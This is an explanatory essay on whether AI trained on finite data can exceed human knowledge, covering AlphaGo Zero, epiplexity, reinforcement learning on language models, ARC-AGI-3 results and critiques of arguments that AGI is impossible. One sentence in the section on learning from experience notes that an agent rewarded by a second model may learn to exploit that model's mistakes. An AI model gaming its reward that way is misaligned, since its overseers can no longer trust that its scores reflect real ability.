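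Broad coverage takes much more training data when cases can combine in many ways. Kang and colleagues got their best results on unfamiliar combinations after training on 60 of the 70 possible ones. With 100 kinds of object, there are about 3.9 million ways to choose four, and the same proportion would be about 3.4 million. Broad data can work at that scale only if a model can learn parts from a small fraction of the combinations and recombine them. Larger models may do this better, but Kang and colleagues didn't test them.

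In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) propose using a weather model to generate extreme events that are missing from every dataset because they haven't happened yet. They made small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the model turned it into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US east coast in 2012. The artificial storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. They found similar storms for four other hurricanes, and suggest that such storms could serve as training data. This would add more extreme weather to the training distribution, along with any errors the weather model makes about extreme storms. The method also requires someone to know what kind of event is missing.

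## Learning from self-play, proof and interaction, since 2017

The rules of a game determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a program can play against itself as often as its designers like and get correct results every time. A weather model can also generate storms that are missing from every record, but it can get them wrong. If a program that learns by playing against itself becomes better than everyone who has ever played the game, then the finite supply of human examples doesn't limit how good a program can become, at least in games.

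### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind, did this for the board game Go in 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it the rules and a neural network with random parameters. For any position on the board, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats four steps:

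1. In each position of a game against itself, the program looks ahead. It simulates 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and uses the network to choose which ones to explore.
2. It picks a move according to how often the search tried each one. This usually gives much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to those of the search and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network then guides the next searches.

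The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same algorithm but also learned from human games.

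The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. A network that imitates experts also learns their mistakes. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described AlphaGo Zero as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored previously unknown variations.

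AlphaGo Zero still learned from finite data. At a couple of hundred moves per game, its first run covered about a billion positions, while Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal ones, so it had to generalise. Its convolutional network helped, because it suits a board on which the same patterns can occur anywhere. The rules also helped, by giving it a perfect world model that it didn't have to learn. Looking ahead with that model raised its rating from 3,055 for the network alone to 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point gap means winning about 75% of games.

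### Where the new knowledge comes from

It is not obvious how a program can learn anything by playing against itself. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, seems to rule it out. Suppose a source W produces data X, and someone computes Y from X without looking at W again. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. For example, if a prize is in one of eight boxes, finding it takes 3 bits of information. A witness who says that it is in one of the first four supplies 1 bit. However long we analyse that statement, those four boxes remain equally likely, and a computer that generates a million imaginary prizes consistent with it doesn't help either.

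AlphaGo Zero learns from games it generates using the rules of Go, which it has from the start. In principle, those rules already determine the best move in every position, so the games remove no uncertainty about it. The trained network also has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program containing the rules, the training method and the starting random numbers would print it.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that both measures miss what such systems learn because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. The product of two primes determines the primes, but someone who knows only that the product is 8,633 still has to work out that they are 89 and 97. Mathematicians similarly learn new theorems from axioms they already know.

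To measure what a limited observer can learn, Finzi and colleagues consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. They pick the one with the smallest total of

length of the program + expected bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities.

The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure an observer can find in this much time. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures how much still looks random to the observer.

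Suppose each file of a certain kind contains a million bits. A 50-bit program that treats every bit as a coin toss needs a million more bits to encode the file, for a total of 1,000,050. A 20,000-bit program that has found some patterns might need 900,000 more, for a total of 920,000, and a 200,000-bit program might need 750,000 more, for a total of 950,000. If these are the only candidates, the second has the smallest total, so the epiplexity is 20,000 bits. Now suppose that a 500-bit program would print the file exactly but takes longer than the time limit T. An observer with enough time would use it, and would find only 500 bits of structure and no randomness. The same file contains more structure for the weaker observer, which needs many learned patterns to replace a calculation it doesn't have time to run.

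Computation can create both apparent randomness and learnable structure. A secure pseudorandom generator turns a short random key into a much longer string. Finzi and colleagues prove that nearly every bit of this string looks random to any observer limited to a practical amount of computing, and that the string has almost no structure for such an observer to learn. They also trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once based on their own state and their two neighbours'. The models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. They soon learned everything there was to learn under rule 15, made no progress under rule 30, and kept improving throughout training under rule 54. The three rules are about equally short, so a short description of the source does not show how much a learner can get from its output.

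In another experiment, the order of the data changed what a model learned. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on records of chess games, putting either the moves or the final position first. Records that start with the final position are harder to predict, because the model has to infer how the game reached it. With enough computing power, models trained on these records predicted less accurately but learned more structure, even though the games were the same.

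This removes the paradox, but Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular new task, since the structure might be irrelevant to it. Their simplest way of estimating epiplexity, from how far and how slowly a model's error falls during training, rests on a heuristic argument. They can prove only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's size, which is far less than networks seem to absorb in practice. Still, the general explanation fits AlphaGo Zero well. The rules of Go determine good play, and the program used days of computation to turn them into something a network could use in a fraction of a second.

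### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect this approach to work far beyond games. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that are rewarded. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they credit human text, examples and preferences with the broad abilities of language models, but predict the next agents will acquire superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience. *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), from Sutton's institute, Amii, summarises this as a system learning autonomously from its own interactions and observations.

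The AlphaGo Zero paper had already argued that expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that it may cap the performance of a system that copies it. Self-play also gets harder as the learner improves. AlphaGo Zero played against versions of itself, which progressed from random play to the strongest in the world, so its games always contained problems near the limit of its ability. A fixed collection of text doesn't get harder as a model learns from it. An agent also sees the results of its own actions, which it can't always infer from a record of what other people did.

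The experience an agent gathers is also finite, so the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it as they do to any other data. The agent also needs a reliable reward. The rules of Go provide one after every game, but no rule determines whether an essay is insightful or a government policy is wise. If a second model supplies the reward in such cases, the agent may learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

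### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics and programming. They start from a base model, which has learned to continue text. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model to do anything it couldn't do before.

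Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose model A solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, while model B always solves one and never solves the other. B scores 50% however many attempts it gets, while A scores 2% with one attempt per problem and about 99% with 256. By this standard A can solve more problems, though B is more useful to someone who wants a correct answer on the first attempt.

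They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled a model's success rate on single attempts but reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. Given many attempts at the 30 problems in a 2024 competition, the base model solved 23, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23. The base model's success doesn't seem to come from lucky guesses. When Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest problems, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for most of the problems. They concluded that the trained model's abilities come from the base model and are limited by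 it.

They attribute this to the model learning only from solutions it produces itself. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the eight attempts per problem used in this experiment will include a solution less than 1% of the time. If all eight fail, the method in the table learns nothing from that problem. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this difficulty because every game has a winner, even when both players move at random. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on solutions from a stronger model surpassed its base at every number of attempts. The small model could therefore learn more, but its own attempts hadn't produced the solutions it needed.

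The decline in the table isn't universal. When Yue and colleagues compared six training methods, three scored above the base model on the 821 problems with 256 attempts, by at most 0.6 points. On an easier set of 500 problems, all six scored slightly above it. In programming, a trained model solved at least one problem that its base model had not. These differences are too small to show that training added abilities, but they make it hard to claim that training always removes them.

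*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can extend a skill to harder problems. It used the puzzle Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target number. After training on puzzles with three or four numbers, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved nearly 70% of those with five when it had 32 attempts. With six numbers, models solved about 40%. The paper also found that models could reuse parts of familiar solutions to build forms of calculation absent from their training.

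What reinforcement learning can teach a model may depend mainly on whether the model has already seen skills combined. *Select and Improve* (2026) used problems that chain together several small calculations. If the model's earlier training included chains of two, reinforcement learning greatly improved its results on chains of three to five. If it had seen only single calculations, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do every part. This conflicts with an earlier study in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning builds new combinations only from component skills the model already has. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on single operations barely helped with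 long sequences of them, while practice on sequences helped with both. Accuracy still fell sharply on long sequences, because one early error can make all the later steps wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that models can go beyond what the base model can do if they train on a suitable succession of problems.

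Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a sense the base model can already produce every proof, and Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would find one with enough attempts. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99%, it will succeed in about 90% of attempts. The model could already produce every step, but only after training can it solve the problem in practice. Yue and colleagues' result is good evidence that short training runs on models of up to 32 billion parameters mostly make existing solutions more reliable. They leave open whether much longer training would do more.

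### New results in mathematics

A program can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, much as it can apply the rules of Go to decide who won. It checks every step to determine whether the proof follows from the axioms, so a model can search for proofs that no person has found and learn from the ones that pass. Proofs in ordinary prose still need expert readers, and the program can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended.

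In May 2026 an AI system refuted a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (Zhang, 2026, *Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?*). Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, calls the refutation a genuine conceptual advance. He thinks the system introduced some small new abstractions rather than trying every possibility, though it was still combining ideas from the existing mathematical literature.

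OpenAI similarly claims in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, and links to a proof. The conjecture is that in any network of points and lines that stays connected when any one line is removed, one can choose loops that together use every line exactly twice. OpenAI's announcement is not independent confirmation of the result.

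The Erdős refutation is direct evidence against a ceiling set by human data, because the answer cannot have been in the training data if nobody knew it. It is also compatible with Mullainathan's remark about existing ideas, since the axioms already determined the answer and the literature supplied useful tools, though these still had to be combined. The refutation doesn't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning, because it could have come from better use of what the model had already learned from text.

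### Learning a new game efficiently

AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go after 4.9 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, considers this difference central. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalise. He argued that skill alone is not enough to show intelligence, because a developer can produce skill at almost any one task by supplying enough knowledge or practice. The *Leaderboard* of ARC Prize, which runs the tests, therefore shows the cost of each system's answers as well as its score.

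The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a player has to explore each game, work out its aim and then achieve it. People solved all 135 games without any preparation. The score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A score of 63% therefore doesn't mean solving 63% of the games. A system could get it by solving every level with about 26% more actions than the human player.

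Scores on ARC Prize's standard test rose quickly in 2026.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

The first figure comes from the April revision of ARC Prize's paper on the test. The original version gave the best March score as 0.37%, for a different model. The score for Opus 4.8 comes from Alberto's newsletter *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, which predicted in the summer that models would master the test by the end of the year.

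Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the standard harness, the model carries forward notes it selects. The other harness, called a Provider Adapter, lets it use OpenAI's own features for managing memory. OpenAI had argued in July that such features matter. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with two settings that kept its earlier reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. In the official test, the harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI described the improvement as a tripling, so the settings apparently don't account for all of the nearly fivefold difference between 7.8% and 38.3%.

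Chollet accepts general settings that are available to all customers and weren't developed for this test, but not software built to solve it. This seems reasonable, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between companies, while the 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do with a working memory. On 28 October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) still gave these two scores as Astra's results.

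These scores don't show that the models are efficient learners in Chollet's full sense. The formula counts actions within a game, but not how much the model calculated between them or how many similar games it saw in training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, and so could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made the set, thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type. Even so, a rise from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months refutes any claim that models trained on finite data can't learn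 to play games they haven't seen.

### When only the world can check

A program can test a move in Go, a formal proof or an action in an ARC game by computation alone, but it can't test claims about the physical world that way. Silver and Hassabis hoped in 2017 that similar techniques would help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. A program can practise on a simulated material, but the simulation is only as accurate as the theory or data behind it, and the program may learn its errors too.

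The data-processing inequality applies here in full. As with the frames of the falling apple, measurements that two theories predict equally well can't show which is right, however long a learner thinks about them. The learner can compute where the theories disagree and which experiment would decide between them, as physicists did before the eclipse of 1919, but someone still has to make the observation. Collecting such observations is slow. If each experiment took an hour, a laboratory running them one after another would need about 560 years to complete as many experiments as AlphaGo Zero played games in three days.

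Existing measurements can also contain structure that nobody has had the time or skill to extract. Johannes Kepler found the shape of Mars's orbit in observations that Tycho Brahe had already made. So a learner might make discoveries in empirical science without new data, provided the old data favour the right answer.

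## Arguments since 2022 that data cannot yield general intelligence

Past data may give no reason to prefer one prediction over another about a system that never repeats itself. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that people and their surroundings are systems of this kind, and that artificial general intelligence is therefore mathematically impossible. They first made this case in a 2022 book, which had a second edition in 2025, and they answer their critics in the essay. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that the human mind may be a kind of computation, but claim to prove that learning to imitate it from examples would take far too long.

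Landgrebe and Smith's argument needs a different test from that of van Rooij and colleagues, because the two identify different obstacles. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort impossibility results by what makes the task impossible, and distinguish limits of induction from intractability. Landgrebe and Smith claim a limit of induction, that the past doesn't determine what a learner needs to know. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the problem is intractable, so although the examples may determine a good answer, nobody could find it in a feasible time.

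### From complex systems to impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith's argument comes down to four premises:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely a person living in a natural and social environment.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so samples of their past behaviour do not represent their future behaviour.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system, whether by writing equations or by training a network.
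4. Computers can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.

They conclude that no computer, however fast, will ever reproduce the behaviour of a complex system. They use "complex" to mean that a system evolves, is out of equilibrium, depends on its context and has no stable set of possible states. A jet engine might be complicated but not complex in this sense, if equations capture what it does. Their main examples of abilities that machines will lack are holding a dialogue, in which the speakers' intentions keep changing, and adapting spontaneously to new situations.

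### Averages over people and over time

A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity, if the average over a long time in one run equals the average over all possible runs. If X(t) is the quantity at time t and E[X] is its average over all runs, this means that

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞.

For example, one person who rolls a die a million times will get an average close to 3.5, and so will a million people who roll once each.

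Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite case with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But over many rounds, a single player wins about half the time. One win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so the player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

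Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds, a quarter of the players have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average has risen to $110.25, although three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money.

The usual guarantees in machine learning require future cases to come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and the environment in which people act never meet this condition.

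The gamble doesn't show that a non-ergodic process is hard to learn. Someone who watched one player for 1,000 rounds would discover both factors and see that each comes up about half the time, which is enough to calculate the probabilities of any player's future wealth. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they think lack recurrent patterns. That claim is much stronger than non-ergodicity and doesn't follow from it. A learner can also face unfamiliar cases when a process is ergodic. A regular cycle of seasons is ergodic, yet a model trained only on data from January would be out of distribution in July.

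Solomonoff's bound on prediction error holds for any computable source, even a non-ergodic one. Landgrebe and Smith say they do not claim that the dynamics of a complex system are uncomputable once known. If those dynamics are computable, Solomonoff's ideal predictor would eventually learn to predict such a system as well as its randomness allows. Learners that a computer can run would then be limited by data and computing power, and non-ergodicity alone doesn't show how severely.

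### Simulating a brain

One objection to Landgrebe and Smith starts from physics. The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a person could calculate by following a definite method. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle about nature, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. It states that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't perfectly simulate quantum systems, so Deutsch described a universal quantum computer that could.

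The brain is a finite physical system. If the principle is true, a quantum computer could simulate a brain as precisely as anyone likes, and the simulation would respond to each situation as the brain would. The laws of physics would then allow a machine with human abilities.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that physics offers complete models mainly of artificial or highly idealised systems. They also point out that the simulation would need the brain's initial quantum state and its Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression that determines how that state changes. This would mean describing some 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy. Nobody has such a model or could take the necessary measurements. They argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system,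 and would not predict an open environment.

Landgrebe and Smith's point about measurement is a good answer to anyone who thinks the principle shows how to build an intelligent machine. Like the universal approximation theorem for neural networks, the principle implies that something exists without providing a way to find it. But this answer weakens their conclusion. They are materialists and don't attribute intelligence to anything beyond physics. If the dynamics are computable once known, the impossibility comes from limits on what people can find out, and isn't mathematical like that of solving the halting problem. They nevertheless claim that no machine will ever achieve general intelligence, although the difficulty of measuring 10^26 particles rules out only approaches that depend on measuring a brain.

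The argument about open environments would also count against the original brain, because a person can't predict an open environment either and is still intelligent. A simulated brain connected to cameras and limbs would only have to respond as well as the person would.

### Whether a machine needs the whole model

A system can reach a wide range of goals without copying a human being, just as AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go well without imitating human experts. Landgrebe and Smith contend that intelligent behaviour requires the entire human system to function, since even a partial disturbance, such as intoxication by a psychoactive drug, impairs the brain. Such impairment shows that a brain depends on its parts, but not that every intelligent system needs the same parts. A stroke can impair a chess player, for example, but a chess program doesn't need blood vessels.

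Premise 3 also depends on what counts as an adequate model. Landgrebe and Smith accept that there are partial models of complex systems, such as language models, which mostly get syntax right. They deny only that any model could capture a system's total behaviour. But an agent's model needs only the distinctions that matter to its goals. Landgrebe and Smith count all of inanimate nature as complex, which includes the atmosphere, yet learned models make useful weather forecasts days ahead.

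*Flexible Swarm Learning May Outpace Foundation Models in Essential Tasks* (Samadi and Schuppert, 2025) considers patients in intensive care, whose organs affect one another in so many ways that past records rarely contain a close match. If a patient's condition depended on 1,000 variables with only two values each, there would be about 10^301 combinations. A single model would need an impossible amount of data to learn them all without prior assumptions. Samadi and Schuppert suggest using a network of small models instead. Each would represent one function of the body and keep learning from the patient's latest measurements, which might let the network adapt as the patient's condition changes.

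In their case study, such a network forecast blood oxygen after an abrupt change in the patient's condition. It recovered its accuracy after about 10 minutes of new data, while a single large model took about 200 minutes. This is one test of the researchers' own method, and the comparison was with an ordinary regression model rather than a modern foundation model trained on broad data. But it illustrates how a learner can cope with a changing system by repeatedly correcting a limited model, without needing a sample that represents all of the system's future behavior.

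Samadi and Schuppert are sceptical about learning from data alone. They say learned models can only interpolate unless a smoothness assumption or prior knowledge is built in, which allows some extrapolation. Their claim is therefore that extrapolation requires an inductive bias. They also think a system whose prior knowledge comes from people can never surpass human expertise. AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go, is a counterexample.

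People manage in the same non-ergodic world, which is the hardest fact for Landgrebe and Smith to explain. They say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. Since nobody has a complete mathematical model of the world, an adequate response evidently doesn't require one. People also have more preparation than the phrase suggests, because their brains are the result of a long evolutionary history and they learn throughout childhood.

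Landgrebe and Smith's best defence is that brains use abilities that leave no trace in any data. The second edition of their book discusses practical intelligence, the largely unconscious skill behind much of what people do, and the essay claims that relevant training data for it could never be available. This is plausible for models that learn only from written text. Few people could write down how they keep their balance on ice, so even a million descriptions might omit most of the skill. But a robot can collect its own data by moving, falling and trying again. To rule out learning the skill this way, one would have to show that it leaves no trace even in the results of actions, which people themselves learn from.

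Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on sequences of symbols absent from their training data, and that tests with constantly renewed, unseen problems will show this. The rapid gains on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 count against the strong form of this prediction. Much of the essay criticises benchmarks whose questions had leaked into training data, but Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed tests don't show that an ability is absent.

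Even without the premise that an intelligent machine must reproduce the whole human system, the argument gives good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a particular person from measurements or records. It also shows that no fixed dataset can guarantee good performance in a world that keeps changing. That would be a serious problem for a model that stopped learning when its training ended, but less so for one that kept observing the world and correcting itself.

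### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij and colleagues assume that machine learning has almost everything that Landgrebe and Smith say it lacks. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has error-free, unbiased examples of human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also assume that a suitable program exists, so the remaining problem is to find it.

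A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n³. At a billion steps per second, when n is 90, a method that takes n³ steps finishes in less than a thousandth of a second, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 39 billion years. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem is tractable, although nobody has proved it.

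In the formal version of Dr Ingenia's problem, a situation s is a string of n bits and a behaviour is a string of m bits. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, people might show those in a smaller set B_s in situation s. Dr Ingenia can draw pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D, and has to find a program of at most K bits whose output A(s) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

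The fraction is the success rate of a random guess. The margin ε(n) can be very small, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². For example, if 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are appropriate, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program would have to succeed at least 1.01% of the time. Dr Ingenia needs only a similarly small probability δ(n) of finding such a program.

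The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each string of n bits has a label, 0 or 1. Either a fast program of at most k bits always gives the right label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to determine which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable (NP-hard), even though the two cases are very different.

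Van Rooij and colleagues show that a tractable method for Dr Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and give the method examples of them.
2. Test the program it returns on new examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best result.
4. If that program does clearly better than guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

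Suppose the best program gets 5,300 out of 10,000 new labels right. Guessing would typically get between 4,900 and 5,100 right, so the result is very unlikely to be luck, and a perfect program must exist. Each step takes a feasible amount of time, so the whole procedure would tractably solve a problem that has no tractable solution. They infer that no tractable method for learning human-like behaviour exists.

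They conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human in casual use but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend the claim to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each also applies to an unlimited range of situations. They also reject building a mind piece by piece, because tractably making and combining the pieces would be a tractable solution to the whole problem, which they argue is impossible.

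### Whose behaviour the proof covers

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identifies a gap between the theorem and these conclusions. The informal description defines D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows D to be any distribution that a program can sample efficiently. A method might learn well from human behaviour and fail on the artificial strings of Perfect-vs-Chance. It could not then be used to solve that problem, and the contradiction would disappear.

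The same reasoning would imply that tasks computers already do well are intractable to learn. Nothing in the proof depends on the data being about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet" and conclude that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done this well since 2012. One could reply that the networks somehow succeeded at an intractable task, so Guerzhoy gives an easier example. The proof would also imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, which a computer can calculate by averaging the pixel values.

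A hard class of problems can contain many easy ones. Deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together is NP-hard, but it is easy if each condition involves only two variables. Showing that a particular list is hard requires examining that list. Likewise, proving that human behaviour is unlearnable would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Existing knowledge suggests that human behaviour has a great deal of structure, as when chess players' moves obey the rules of chess.

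Another difficulty is that the theorem sets a very low standard of success. Taken literally, it implies that no feasible method can find a program that is even slightly better than random guessing at choosing human-like behaviour. If behaviours are strings of letters, nearly every random guess is gibberish. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would be far more human-like, and current language models do much better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail their standard, but the evidence they cite is that these systems deviate from people under rigorous tests. A system can deviate from people in many ways and still beat random guessing by a wide margin.

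Guerzhoy considers whether finding an unlearnable part of human behaviour could repair the proof. People can follow complicated algorithms with pen and paper, for example to encrypt a message. If the training data omit a secret key, no learner can predict the encrypted text. But another person couldn't predict it either, so we learn little about intelligence from this failure. If the data include the intermediate steps, or a program for the algorithm, learning may become easy. An unlearnable part also wouldn't be enough to restore the theorem, since Dr Ingenia needs only a slight advantage on average over all situations.

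A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias. A learner can work well on human behaviour without working on everything, just as convolutional networks suit pictures better than arbitrary data. According to a summary of one of van Rooij's talks by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, the theorem states that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Developers make such assumptions whenever they choose a type of network. The theorem doesn't rule out suitable assumptions for human behaviour, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that any are available.

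Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer to Guerzhoy. He says van Rooij considers it significant that the proof covers only distributions that a program can sample efficiently, which would make it narrower than a theorem about all distributions. Guerzhoy replies that these still include distributions no human could produce, such as ones consisting mostly of ungrammatical strings. Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed* reports on a 2026 article in which van Rooij and Guest warn psychologists about relying on AI. The article repeats the claim that AI systems are decoys, citing the 2024 paper in support.

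### What the theorem still proves

If D can be any distribution that a program can sample efficiently, the proof does show that, on standard assumptions, no tractable method can learn from every such distribution, even if a small, fast program generates the right answers perfectly. As Guerzhoy says, researchers have known in general terms since Valiant's work in 1984 that some easily computed rules are hard to learn. The point still matters when people answer the no-free-lunch theorems by saying that real problems tend to be simple. A rule can have a short description and yet be impossible to find from examples in a feasible time, as with the output of a secure pseudorandom generator. Efficient learning therefore requires the world to be simple in a way that suits the learner.

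The paper's advice to cognitive scientists doesn't depend on the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues warn against assuming that a system that behaves like a person must work like one. Different algorithms can sort the same list, so a sorted list doesn't show which algorithm produced it. Even a perfect imitation of human behaviour would therefore leave open how people think. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

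In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) examined prominent arguments that language models can't reach human-level language. He found that a surprising number reduce to claims about what a model can learn from a feasible amount of data, though some seem to be about what computers can compute or what networks can represent. Yann LeCun's view that language models lack a world model is one example, because a large enough network could represent one.

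Guerzhoy also points out that physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If that task is intractable for any physical process, then either an extraordinarily unlikely event occurred or computer scientists are wrong about which problems are tractable. This is a strong objection to the paper's broadest claim, that creating human-level cognition is intractable in itself. It is weaker against the narrower claim about learning from examples of human behaviour, because evolution took billions of years, involved a planet full of organisms, and selected them for surviving and reproducing, not for matching a set of examples.

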